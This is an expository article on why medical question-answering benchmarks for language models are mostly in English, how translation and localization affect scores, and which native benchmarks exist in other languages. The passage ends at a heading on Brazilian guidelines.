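# Why medical question-answering tests are mostly in English, and what that means for testing language models in other languages

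## What a medical question-answering benchmark measures

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. Patients, students and doctors now ask them medical questions, and people who want to know how good the answers are usually look first at a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows models to be compared. In medicine the tasks are mostly exam questions, and the best-known collections are in English. A hospital in Milan that is considering a model for its patients is therefore likely to start from the model's score on questions written for future American or Indian doctors. How much the hospital can learn from that score depends on where the questions came from and how the answers were scored.

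### Two formats and how each becomes a score

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks one of several answers. One question in MedQA, the best known of these sets, describes a 27-year-old man who has pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip, with white blood cells in his urine and a negative urine culture. The options for the cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the recorded correct answer, or key, is chlamydia. A program compares the model's choice with the key. The score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Blind guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

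The program has to identify which option the model chose. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt with the word "Answer" and took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. Current models usually write out some reasoning first, and the program extracts the letter at the end. Neither method requires a doctor to read the answers, which explains much of the format's popularity. Hendrycks and colleagues decided against free-text answers because free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate and lacks a standard metric".

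An open-ended question is one that the model answers in its own words. This is closer to what happens when a patient types a question into a chatbot, but someone or something must then grade the answer. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) had nine clinicians from the UK, the US and India grade each answer on twelve items, including whether it agreed with scientific consensus, how much harm it could do, how likely that harm was, and whether anything important was missing. Five people without medical training separately judged how helpful the answers were. This kind of grading is slow, so many newer benchmarks use a model grader, a second language model that decides whether an answer meets the criteria. The criteria may be a rubric, which is a weighted list for one particular case. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes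 a benchmark that uses rubrics, HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

The same model can perform quite differently in the two formats. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, had the best multiple-choice results of its day, but clinicians in the study by Singhal and colleagues found only 61.9% of its long answers in line with scientific consensus, against 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. They rated 29.7% of its answers as potentially harmful, against 6.5% of the clinicians' answers. The long-answer questions were different from the multiple-choice ones, so format may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

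In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve current models 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer choices, and had a model grader check each free answer against the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the choices. Grading mistakes probably explain little of the drop, since an outside reviewer (a licensed veterinarian) agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the choices, by eliminating implausible ones or recognizing the right one. That seems right but incomplete, because some of the questions make little sense without their options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and a model could complete it with many true statements that don't match the key. The 31-point drop therefore reflects both lost hints and questions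 that became unanswerable, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

### The English question sets

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has questions in English and Chinese. The 12,723 English questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take to practise in the US, and from mock versions of it. All of them were free to read online. Most describe a patient at some length and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. To stay within fair-use law, the team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option from each question. This left four options, which made a lucky guess slightly more likely than in the real exam. Researchers report scores on a test set of 1,273 English questions.

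*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions in 21 subjects from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for those exams. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 words, and typically ask for a single fact. While cleaning the data, the team removed questions that contained certain keywords, including "India". This would have removed the most obviously local questions, but not those that depend on Indian practice without naming the country.

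Another set, *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), tests how well a model reads research. Its questions come from article titles, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce a certain rhythm disorder. The model reads the article's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two candidates for a medical degree, only one of whom could see the conclusion, labelled 1,000 of these questions. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they still could not agree on. Half of the 1,000 form the test set. A program that always answers "yes" scores 55%.

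The last of the multiple-choice sources is MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues built from 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free websites. Medical researchers use six of the subjects, which together have 1,089 test questions: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. The professional medicine questions are practice questions for the US licensing exam, which MedQA also partly draws on.

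In 2022 Singhal and colleagues combined these four with three sets of open-ended questions from the public as MultiMedQA. LiveQA has 104 test questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA has 674 questions about drugs. The team added HealthSearchQA, which has 3,375 health questions that people often type into a search engine. All seven sets are in English.

The early scores on these benchmarks are now history. The best program that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried on the English MedQA questions in 2020 got 36.7%, and Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% two years later. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models in September 2026, with these results on the three sets that they share with MultiMedQA:

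| Set | First published model score | Best score, September 2026 | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 36.7% (2020) | 94.7% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 47% (2022) | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 68.1% (2019) | 81.6% | 78% |

The human scores should be read with some caution because the 90% for MedMCQA is the average of top candidates in the Indian exams, and the 78% for PubMedQA comes from a single person.

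MedQA is saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and the top three models on its final list scored about 96.4% to 96.5% (*MedQA*, 2026).

Some of the high scores may also come from models having seen the questions in training, because the questions have been public for years. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four. Accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions that a model could reconstruct, but this may be because easy questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct, so memory probably doesn't account for most of the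 score. Memory could still affect scores on translated versions of these tests, since a model may have seen the English originals in training.

### From source material to safety claim

A score in a language other than English depends on a series of steps. First, someone turns source material, such as a national exam or a clinical guideline, into questions with an answer key. Someone then translates the questions, unless they were written in the language of the test. A test is called a native benchmark if its questions were written in that language, and a translated benchmark if they were written in another, usually English. The remaining steps are scoring the model's answers, comparing the results with those in other languages, and making a claim about whether the model is safe to use. An error can enter at any step, and later steps will normally carry it forward.

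Exam questions and their answer keys can become outdated. The MedMCQA test set includes questions from as far back as 1991, and medical knowledge has changed a good deal since then. Keys can also be wrong from the start. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve main models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Some of the questions had garbled options. A newer model, asked to audit the keys, judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has settled these cases, and models that learned from similar text may share a mistake. Still, a translator will reproduce any faults in the test set in the second language.

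Translation can make a symptom or a drug name unclear. A model grader may be less reliable in one language than in another, and a program that looks for an answer letter may miss it in a sentence with unfamiliar wording.

The language gap is a model's score in English minus its score in another language on matched questions. Matching matters because a model's scores can differ between exams in the same language. Qwen 3.7 Plus, one of the two best models in the 2026 tests, scored 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA, which are both in English. An 11-point difference between an American exam and an Italian one is therefore no evidence of a language problem.

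Accuracy alone does not show how safe a model is, because it counts every question equally. Confusing two enzymes lowers the score as much as sending home a patient with a heart attack, and the average does not reveal which mistake the model made.

### Translation and localization: a blood pressure of 134/84

Translation puts a question into another language, while localization changes its content or scoring to fit another country's medicine. The two are easy to confuse when the medicine is the same everywhere.

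An invented multiple-choice question might ask whether an adult's confirmed blood pressure of 134/84 mm Hg is normal, elevated, stage 1 hypertension or stage 2 hypertension. The first number is the pressure as the heart contracts, and the second is the pressure between beats. For an American doctor, the correct answer is stage 1 hypertension, which covers readings of 130–139 or 80–89, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). Under the European Society of Cardiology's guideline, summarized in ESC (2024), the correct answer is elevated blood pressure, which covers readings of 120–139 or 70–89, and hypertension starts at 140/90. ESC still listed this as its hypertension guideline in 2026. Van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues (2025), in *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing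 hypertension in 2025*, compared four recent American, European and international guidelines and found that only the American one sets the threshold for hypertension at 130/80.

Even if a translator renders the question into Italian without error, the answer key is wrong for a doctor who follows the European guideline. The correct European answer, "elevated", is listed as a wrong option because it is also an American category (for upper readings of 120–129). A model therefore loses the point if it applies European thresholds to an Italian patient and gets the point if it applies American ones.

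A test might have 100 questions, five of them of this kind, and a model might answer 90 correctly in English, including those five. If the model is just as competent in Italian and adapts to European practice, it scores 85 in Italian, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the answer keys. If it ignores the change of country, it scores 90 and appears to have no gap, but the Milan hospital should worry about this model because its answers to those five questions don't follow European practice.

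To localize the question, someone could change the correct answer to "elevated" and replace the American stages with European categories. Alternatively, they could raise the reading to 144/94 and ask only whether the patient has hypertension, since the answer is yes under both American and European guidelines. Either change requires someone who knows the local guideline, because the problem isn't apparent from the question's wording.

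Other questions about the same reading may need no change. Van den Born and colleagues report that both the American and the ESC guidelines recommend medication at 130–139/80–89 for people who already have cardiovascular disease, type 2 diabetes or chronic kidney disease, so the answer "start a drug" remains correct for these patients after translation. The answer changes for a low-risk patient, because the American guideline recommends medication if the pressure is still 130/80 or higher after three to six months of changes in diet and exercise, whereas ESC reserves drugs in this range for people at higher risk. European guidelines also differ from each other. The European Society of Hypertension labels an upper reading of 134 "high–normal" and advises doctors only to consider drugs at that level, mainly for patients with coronary artery disease. Whoever localizes the question therefore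 has to choose a guideline and should record which one.

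## How large the English share is, and what produces it

Two teams have counted medical benchmarks by language, and both found English in at least four out of five. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) gathered 388 benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026 as candidates for a new index of medical AI, and English appears in 87.89% of them. The same audit also gives English a share of 64.95%, which is correct too but measures something different.

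### Two percentages from one audit

The team calculated the higher figure by dividing the 341 benchmarks that include English by the total of 388. It calculated the lower one by dividing the same 341 by 525 language assignments, a total that counts each benchmark once for every language reported. A multilingual benchmark adds one to the first denominator and several to the second. If there were only two benchmarks, one in English and the other in English, Spanish and Hindi, English would be in 100% of the benchmarks but make up only 50% of the language assignments.

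Chinese has 13.14% of the assignments (69 benchmarks) and Spanish has 2.86% (15 benchmarks). The remaining languages share 100 assignments. A hospital that wants to know how many benchmarks it could use in its own language should look at the share of benchmarks, which is 88% for English, 18% for Chinese and 4% for Spanish.

Both percentages count benchmarks regardless of size, so a set with 50 Spanish questions counts as much as one with 50,000. They also count translated benchmarks the same as native ones. *Beyond Counting Datasets* (Yu, Asai and colleagues, 2022) examined 156 public language datasets of all kinds and warned that such counts can mislead, because many datasets are translated or automatically converted from English. Some of the 15 Spanish benchmarks may therefore contain American exam questions translated into Spanish.

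The other count is smaller and a year older. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of 56 medical benchmarks and also recorded their languages.

| | InclusionMed | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks counted | 388 | 56 |
| Period covered | May 2023 to September 2026 | January 2018 to July 2025 |
| With English | 341 (88%) | 45 (80%) |
| With Chinese | 69 (18%) | 17 (30%) |
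| Other languages | Spanish 15 (4%), the rest 100 assignments in total | about 2 to 6 benchmarks each |

The table is not evidence that the English share is rising and the Chinese share falling, because the two teams chose their benchmarks so differently. Chen and colleagues began with 482 publications and dropped benchmarks without public data or code. They kept older benchmarks only if these had at least 50 citations, and recent ones only if a leading venue had accepted them or they covered a new kind of task. The InclusionMed inventory is much less selective and includes 93 benchmarks with no public materials for reproducing the results. The percentages also describe medical benchmarks in general, not just question answering, since one list includes collections of chest X-rays and the other includes 49 tests of models acting as agents.

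Both teams probably missed more non-English benchmarks than English ones. Chen and colleagues searched research databases with English keywords such as "medical benchmark", which would rarely turn up a test described only in an Italian journal. Datasets for other tasks are also hard to find by language. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) covers datasets for summarizing text in 104 languages, 81 of which appear only inside multilingual collections, and no single platform lets researchers search them all by language. Still, the omissions would have to be very large to change the overall result. For the share of benchmarks with English to fall from 88% to 50%, the InclusionMed team would have to have missed 294 benchmarks without any English.

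### American settings

The benchmarks are concentrated by country as well as by language. These are separate measures, since a question in English could describe a patient in Nairobi or Dublin. The InclusionMed index includes five benchmarks with 1,034 tasks in total. The team could identify a country for 338 of these tasks, and 318 of those (94%) were set in the United States. This result can't be extended from the five indexed benchmarks to all 388.

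The figure of 318 probably understates how much of the material is American. The index includes 75 cases about the administration of American healthcare and 312 diagnostic cases adapted from the published records of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, so at least 387 tasks are American in origin. Presumably many of the hospital cases name no country, so a translator could miss what needs localizing, as with the blood-pressure question.

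### The claim that 95% of evaluations are in English

Garg and Fetzer (2025) give a higher figure for the English share in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* Citing a systematic review, they write that 95% of 519 evaluations of language models in health between 2022 and 2024 "were conducted in English".

*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 519 studies and classified them by type of data, healthcare task, language-processing task, medical specialty and the quality being measured, such as accuracy or fairness. Most of the studies may well have been in English, but the review gives no figure because it did not record the language of the tests. Two of its results are close to 95%. Accuracy was a main measure in 95.4% of the studies, and only 5% used data from real patient care, so 95%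 did not. The trade publication Inside Precision Medicine repeated the second result as "one in 20" in its report on the version published in the medical journal *JAMA*. Garg and Fetzer most likely misdescribed one of these two results.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reviews 187 evaluations, of which 24 (12.8%) were multilingual. The other 163, about seven in eight, could not have measured a language gap, because that requires testing in at least two languages. These figures don't give the English share, since a study conducted entirely in Chinese would count among the 163.

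### The material that benchmark makers start from

Part of the explanation is that English also dominates language datasets outside medicine, so researchers who turned to medicine came from a field in which it was already the default. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of more than two hundred question-answering and reading datasets on all subjects, found Chinese in second place after English, followed by Russian and Japanese. Even German had little or nothing of its own outside multilingual collections. For Italian, the survey mentions a machine translation of a well-known English dataset.

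The best-documented cause within medicine is the source material. A benchmark made from existing text, such as MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA, usually keeps the language of that text. Chen and colleagues criticize benchmark makers for preferring convenient sources, especially exam questions, to data that reflect the complexity of clinical work. Exam questions are convenient because they come with answer options and a key. But doctors may take an exam in one language and see patients in another. For example, many of the doctors who pass the Indian exams behind MedMCQA will treat patients in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

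It is also plausible, but harder to establish, that English-language exams are easier to obtain than others. A benchmark maker needs public past papers, a reliable answer key and terms that allow reuse. If American and Indian exams meet these conditions more often than, say, German or Turkish ones, this could account for a good part of the English share. China fits this explanation, since the MedQA team found usable Chinese exam questions and Chinese is now the second most common language of medical benchmarks. But China also has a very large number of AI researchers, who might have produced many benchmarks from other material if the exams had been unavailable. A better test would compare countries with similar numbers of researchers but different rules about releasing exams.

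Research articles are another source. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed medical systems that look up documents before answering and found that English dominated in all of them. They attribute this mainly to the dominance of English in public medical knowledge collections and in medical datasets. Pointing to the datasets is circular when the question is why they are in English. The knowledge collections are a more helpful explanation, although He and colleagues assert it without measuring it. PubMed, an index of over 36 million citations and abstracts, was the source these systems used most often, with 14 drawing on it. A team that turns PubMed abstracts into questions will get mostly English questions, whatever language its members speak.

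Much the same is true of patient records. The hospital records that He and colleagues list among public sources are from MIMIC-IV, which covers about 430,000 admissions of 300,000 patients between 2008 and 2019. Chen and colleagues credit MIT and Harvard Medical School with decades of work on removing patients' identities from such records and sharing them. The notes come from an American hospital, so a research group in Rome that uses them will build its test in English. However, records can explain only a small part of the English share in early evaluations, because just 5% of the studies Bedi and colleagues reviewed used data from real patient care. Records may matter more for recent benchmarks. Chen and colleagues class 42 of their 56 as clinical, though this category includes simulated consultations as well as tests based on real records.

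### Where the makers work

The InclusionMed team recorded the country of the first institution listed for each benchmark. The United States accounts for 144 benchmarks (37.11%) and China for 124 (31.96%). This concentration would favour English and Chinese, since a team can most easily check questions in a language its members speak.

Location only partly explains the English share. Chinese appears in only 69 of the 388 benchmarks. Even if Chinese institutions made all 69, the other 55 of their 124 benchmarks would have no recorded Chinese version. The team says its language records are incomplete, so the number may change, but recording errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Many researchers in China are evidently building medical tests in English, either because their source material is in English or because they want an international audience.

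The wider research field is somewhat less concentrated. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* reviews 464 studies published between 2022 and July 2025. The first author's institution was in the United States for 33.0% of them, China for 20.3%, Germany for 8.0%, Turkey for 6.7% and Italy for 3.7%. Germany, Turkey and Italy together contributed 85 studies, so the small number of benchmarks in German, Turkish and Italian can't be due to a complete lack of interested researchers.

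The number of people available to build datasets may still matter. Yu and colleagues estimated how many language-technology researchers and online workers were proficient in each language, and found that languages with more of them also had more datasets. A shortage of people could limit what gets built, but a shortage of datasets could also limit the number of researchers, because they tend to work on languages that already have data. Public funding could increase both. The study covered general datasets, and a medical benchmark also needs people who know medicine, so fewer people are qualified to build one in any language.

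### Reporting scores on the same tests

Researchers have good reason to keep using an established benchmark. In He and colleagues' list of the datasets on which teams tested their systems, MedQA and MedMCQA each appear in six studies, MMLU in five and PubMedQA in three, while most of the others appear in only one or two. MedExpQA, the one they describe as multilingual, appears in two studies, including the paper that introduced it.

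The repeated use of English tests such as MedQA is documented, and we can infer the reason fairly safely. A team with a new model wants to show that it does better than earlier models, which already have MedQA scores. If the team uses an Italian exam instead, it has few scores to compare with its own unless it also pays to run the older models on the Italian questions. Each new paper adds another English score for comparison, which gives the next team more reason to use an English test.

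This habit better explains which benchmarks people report than how many exist in each language. It could reduce the number of non-English benchmarks only indirectly, by discouraging people from building tests they expect others to ignore.

Dropping saturated English tests does not necessarily reduce the English share. The InclusionMed team excluded three medical knowledge benchmarks because the top three models each scored at least 85 out of 100 on them, but the five benchmarks in its index are no more multilingual. English is the language of 964 of the 1,034 tasks (93%), followed by Portuguese with 29, Estonian with 21 and Spanish with 12. The other eight tasks cover five more languages, so Chinese can have at most four. Anyone who adopts the index as a new standard will still be comparing models almost entirely in English.

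### Doctors' time, privacy and licences

Good medical benchmarks need doctors to write questions, check answer keys or grade answers, and their time is expensive. HealMed, a translated medical benchmark, involved 23 reviewers. This expense exists in every language, so it favours English only under certain conditions, such as when a team can afford only one round of expert review and chooses English because most potential users can read it. It also favours English if doctors who speak the other language and have time for the work are harder to find than English-speaking ones. Both conditions are plausible, but a single large project can't show how often they hold.

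Many teams avoid paying for doctors' time. Chen and colleagues found that 31 of their 56 benchmarks had no clear data audit or expert review, and only 23% explicitly reported involving field experts. A multiple-choice set based on an official exam needs little extra work from doctors, because the examiners have already written the answer key. The cost of doctors' time is therefore more likely to hold back open-ended tests with rubrics than exam-based ones, and it only weakly explains why a country with a published exam would have no benchmark at all.

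Privacy rules and licences also restrict what researchers can release. He and colleagues report that several groups built systems on clinical data that remain unpublished because of privacy concerns. In the InclusionMed inventory, only 104 of the 388 benchmarks came with enough material to reproduce the results directly. Another 111 had part of the material, 80 had restricted or conditional access, and 93 had nothing public. Access is therefore a widespread problem, but the inventory's access figures are not broken down by language. Most of the affected benchmarks must include English, since 341 of the 388 do.

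Privacy rules would increase the English share only if they blocked more data in other languages than in English, which could be the case in Europe. An Italian counterpart to MIMIC would need hospitals willing to share records under EU data protection law and a reliable way to remove names and addresses from Italian notes. Copyright might have a similar effect. The MedQA team relied on fair use, an American legal doctrine, when it reused exam questions, and a team elsewhere might need the exam board's permission. The privacy and copyright restrictions are well documented, but their effects on the English share are reasonable hypotheses.

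Restrictions also affect the count. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks without public data or code, so a test that a German hospital built from its own records and kept private would not appear among their 56.

### The standing of non-English datasets

The last proposed cause is academic peer review. *QA Dataset Explosion* cites reports that reviewers are biased against datasets in languages other than English, regarding them as "niche" and low-impact. Such work then tends to end up in less prestigious venues, which makes it risky for early-career researchers. Reviewers may also see a dataset as derivative if it follows the design of a successful English one. The survey objects that adapting a method to another language can require real innovation, and that reviewers readily accept equally small changes to model design.

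Multilingual datasets are easier to publish, but they are expensive to build. Of the large multilingual question-answering sets in the survey, only the smallest came from a team with no affiliation to Google, Apple or Facebook. A university group that wants to build a good test in one language may therefore have to compete for attention with company tests that cover many languages.

This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of reports rather than a comparison of acceptance rates, and it concerns language technology in general in 2021. Medical journals may judge differently, since a clinical editor in Italy has reason to care whether a model works in Italian. Where the bias exists, it would lower the count of non-English benchmarks in two ways. Researchers would build fewer of them, and Chen and colleagues, who selected recent benchmarks partly by whether a leading venue had accepted them,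 would be less likely to include the ones that were built.

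## Benchmarks built from a country's own exams and guidelines

A country that examines its own doctors already has most of what a native benchmark needs: questions in the local language, answers that examiners have approved, and human candidates to compare with. Since 2019, researchers have turned exam questions from Spain, France, Japan, Korea, Iran and Vietnam into tests for language models, and others have done the same with Italian and Chinese exams. These tests come closer to local practice than a translated American exam can. Most still measure whether a model can pick the right option, so two newer projects start from clinical guidelines and records instead.

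### How past exams become a benchmark

For *PersianMedQA*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) collected PDF files of 14 years of Iran's residency and pre-residency exams from the government's exam centre. Medical graduates sit these exams to enter specialist training. The team used a program to remove duplicates, including questions that differed only slightly in wording. They also dropped every question that relied on an image, such as an X-ray, to keep the benchmark text-only.

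The answer key came from the exam centre. Specialists there review each answer, students and doctors can object during a public comment period, and a final review settles the objections. The team deleted questions with garbled option numbers or more than one plausible answer.

Most questions already had a specialty label. For the rest, medical specialists and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose labels independently and agreed more than 90% of the time. The finished set has 20,785 four-option questions in 23 specialties, and about 70% of them concern patients rather than basic science. Researchers report scores on a test portion of 5,236 questions.

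The last step, comparing models with people, is often the weakest. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues give a human baseline of 75% but don't say whose score it is. Even an official pass mark would be an imperfect comparison, because the human candidates also had to answer the image questions that the team removed.

### What the Iranian questions show

The team tested 41 models on the Persian questions and on English translations made by Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.1% in Persian and 80.7% in English. Most of the weaker models did better in English. DeepSeek-Chat-V3, for example, scored 68.1% in Persian and 73.3% in English.

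Models adapted to Persian did poorly. PersianMind scored 24.2% in Persian, about what random guessing would give, and Dorna2 scored 34.9%. But Dorna2 is a small model, and it scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size and family, which got 30.9%, so these results don't show that training on Persian text is useless.

Depending on the model, 3–10% of the questions got a correct answer only in Persian. One asks how to prevent tetanus in a 13-year-old with a dog bite. Children in Iran typically get their last routine tetanus dose at age six, so this patient had it seven years ago. The Iranian protocol calls for both a vaccine booster and ready-made antibodies, whereas Western guidelines often recommend the booster alone. The model gave the Iranian answer in Persian and the Western one in English. The question doesn't say that the patient lives in Iran, so the only clue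 was the Persian language, which even an accurate translation removes.

Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that 3–10% of the questions require knowledge specific to Persian language and practice. A model that rates two options about equally will sometimes be right in one language and wrong in the other by chance, and the team traced some of these differences to mistranslated terms. The figure also leaves out questions about Iranian practice that a model got right in both languages or wrong in both.

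The answer keys can also become outdated, since the exams go back to 2011. If Iran added a booster at age 12, for example, the recorded answer to the tetanus question could become wrong.

As with the English exams, the options contain clues to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35.6% right when given the four options without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on medical ethics (46.8%), where an option that mentions informed consent is likely to be correct.

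It is harder to tell whether the models had already seen the questions in training. The team searched the web for fewer than 50 of them and found few matches. It also found that accuracy was about as high on the 2023 and 2024 exams as on earlier ones, and those two years' exams appeared too late to be in most of the models' training data. This is better evidence, but the strongest models were among the newest, so their training data may have included those exams. The authorities release the papers after each round, and test-preparation companies have circulated them for more than a decade.

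### Vietnam: questions from many sources

*VM14K* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drew about 100,000 raw questions from Vietnamese textbooks, exams, online quizzes and flashcards rather than from a single official archive. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the questions from the text and added missing topic and difficulty labels. A program then removed near-duplicates, which are common in Vietnamese because the same word may appear with different accent marks.

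Without a central exam board, the team had to check the answers itself. It compared each source answer with the answers of language models and sent the disagreements to medical annotators, starting with easy questions, on which everyone ought to agree. This order saves effort, but a wrong source answer would get little attention if the models gave the same one. In three months the team verified 14,000 questions, sampled evenly from 34 specialties so that common diseases would not dominate. It keeps 2,000 questions private to make them less likely to appear in models' training data.

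DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in a single run, with 78.2%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 75.7% and GPT-4o with 72.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only about three points lower on the hardest questions, which describe patients, than on the easiest, which ask for definitions. Nguyen and colleagues give no human score, so readers cannot tell whether 78.2% would be a good result for a Vietnamese doctor.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When the team ran each model three times with the options in a different order and took a majority vote, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose from 72.5% to 85.0% and overtook DeepSeek-R1, which stayed at about 78%. Nguyen and colleagues had inferred that skill in Vietnamese matters more than medical ability in English, because Qwen3 does about as well as DeepSeek-R1 or better on MedQA but worse on their own questions. Qwen3's lead under majority voting weakens that conclusion.

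### Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean exams

The oldest of these sets is the Spanish *HEAD-QA* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019), built from exams for specialist posts in Spain's health system. *Interpretable Multi-Step Reasoning with Knowledge Extraction on Complex Healthcare Question Answering* (2020) gives its size as 6,765 questions from 2013 to 2017 and lists six fields: medicine, nursing, pharmacology, psychology, biology and chemistry. A high score therefore covers much besides medicine. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) expanded the set in *HEAD-QA v2* to over 12,000 questions from ten years of exams. They found that larger models with better reasoning did better, while elaborate prompting and document search added little.

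A benchmark built from a country's own exams can end up being used as an English test. HEAD-QA came with an English translation, and some studies, including the 2020 one, have used only that translation. *MediQAl* (2025), which introduces a newer set of French exam questions, lists HEAD-QA among the English datasets.

*FrenchMedMCQA* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,105 questions taken from a website for students and professionals. All of them come from exams for a specialist diploma in pharmacy, so the set reveals little about how well a model can diagnose. Each question has five options, and 2,025 have more than one correct answer. The strictest scoring rule gives a point only if a model selects all the correct options and no others. The best early model did this for 18.6% of the test questions. Models trained on English medical text tended to do better than one trained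 on general French.

The standard Japanese set is IgakuQA, which contains questions from Japan's national medical licensing exams. *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 1,988 of these questions, from the 2018 to 2022 exams, but kept only 199 for testing. A score near 73% therefore has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *KorMedMCQA*, collected 7,469 questions from Korean licensing exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists from 2012 to 2024. They tested 59 models and examined whether MedQA scores could substitute for Korean ones. Their results pointed to substantial linguistic and clinical differences between Korea and the United States. For example, according to *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), the doctors'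 exam includes questions on Korean healthcare law, which a translated American exam would not cover. The same study shows why it is worth looking at each profession separately, since Qwen-1.5-110B averaged 65.3% across the Korean exams but scored only 48.4% on the doctors' exam.

| Benchmark | Language | Source | Questions | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA | Spanish | Specialist-entry exams in six fields | 6,765 | GPT-4: 85.7% |
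| FrenchMedMCQA | French | Pharmacy diploma exams | 3,105 | GPT-4: 56.6% |
| IgakuQA | Japanese | Medical licensing exams | 1,988 | GPT-4: 72.9% |
| KorMedMCQA | Korean | Licensing exams for four professions | 7,469 | GPT-4: 76.5% (doctors' exam) |
| PersianMedQA | Persian | Residency exams | 20,785 | GPT-4.1: 83.1% |
| VM14K | Vietnamese | Exams, textbooks and online quizzes | 14,000 | DeepSeek-R1: 78.2% |

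All the models in the table are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The scores also don't show which languages GPT-4 handles best, because each row uses different questions.

### Collections that cover several languages

Two collections combine such sets, which can encourage comparisons between languages despite the problems with making them. Qiu and colleagues built MMedBench from existing sets in six languages: MedQA (English and Chinese), IgakuQA (Japanese), FrenchMedMCQA (French), HEAD-QA (Spanish) and RuMedDaNet (Russian). All the questions were written in these languages, not translated into them. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each answer, and reviewers accepted 94.7% of the explanations they checked.

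GPT-4's scores of 83.6% in Russian and 78.0% in English aren't directly comparable, because the Russian questions have two options and the English questions have four. Guessing alone would score 50% in Russian and 25% in English. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 100, GPT-4 does better in English, with 71 compared with 67 in Russian. Even these adjusted scores don't measure a language gap, because the questions aren't matched.

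The second collection is XMedBench, from *Apollo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its English, Chinese, French and Spanish questions were originally written in those languages. Wang and colleagues found no local exams for Arabic and Hindi, so, in what they call a compromise, they translated MMLU's medical questions with Google Translate and had practising physicians correct the translations.

MMedBench and XMedBench both take their French questions from FrenchMedMCQA, yet GPT-4 scores 56.6% on the French questions in MMedBench and 89.7% on those in XMedBench. XMedBench probably left out the questions with several correct answers, which would explain much of the 33-point difference. Its prompt tells the model to select one answer, and its score of 89.72% matches 288 correct answers out of 321, the number of single-answer questions in the French test set. The MMedBench score matches 352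 correct answers out of all 622 questions.

In XMedBench, only the MMLU questions allow a comparison of the same questions across languages. GPT-4 answered 86.0% of them correctly in English, 62.2% in Hindi and 56.4% in Arabic, though translation errors may have contributed to these gaps.

### Local medicine in English

The Hindi part of XMedBench is in a local language, but its medical content is mostly American. AfriMed-QA, a benchmark from 2024, takes its questions from medical schools in several African countries, but they are in English. Because English is a language of medical training in much of Africa, this is a sensible way to test whether a model knows the diseases and treatments that an African doctor deals with. A model could do well on it and still misunderstand a patient who writes in Hausa or Swahili.

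Someone counting benchmarks by language would still record AfriMed-QA as another English benchmark and the Hindi version of MMLU as progress for India.

### Brazil: testing knowledge of national guidelines

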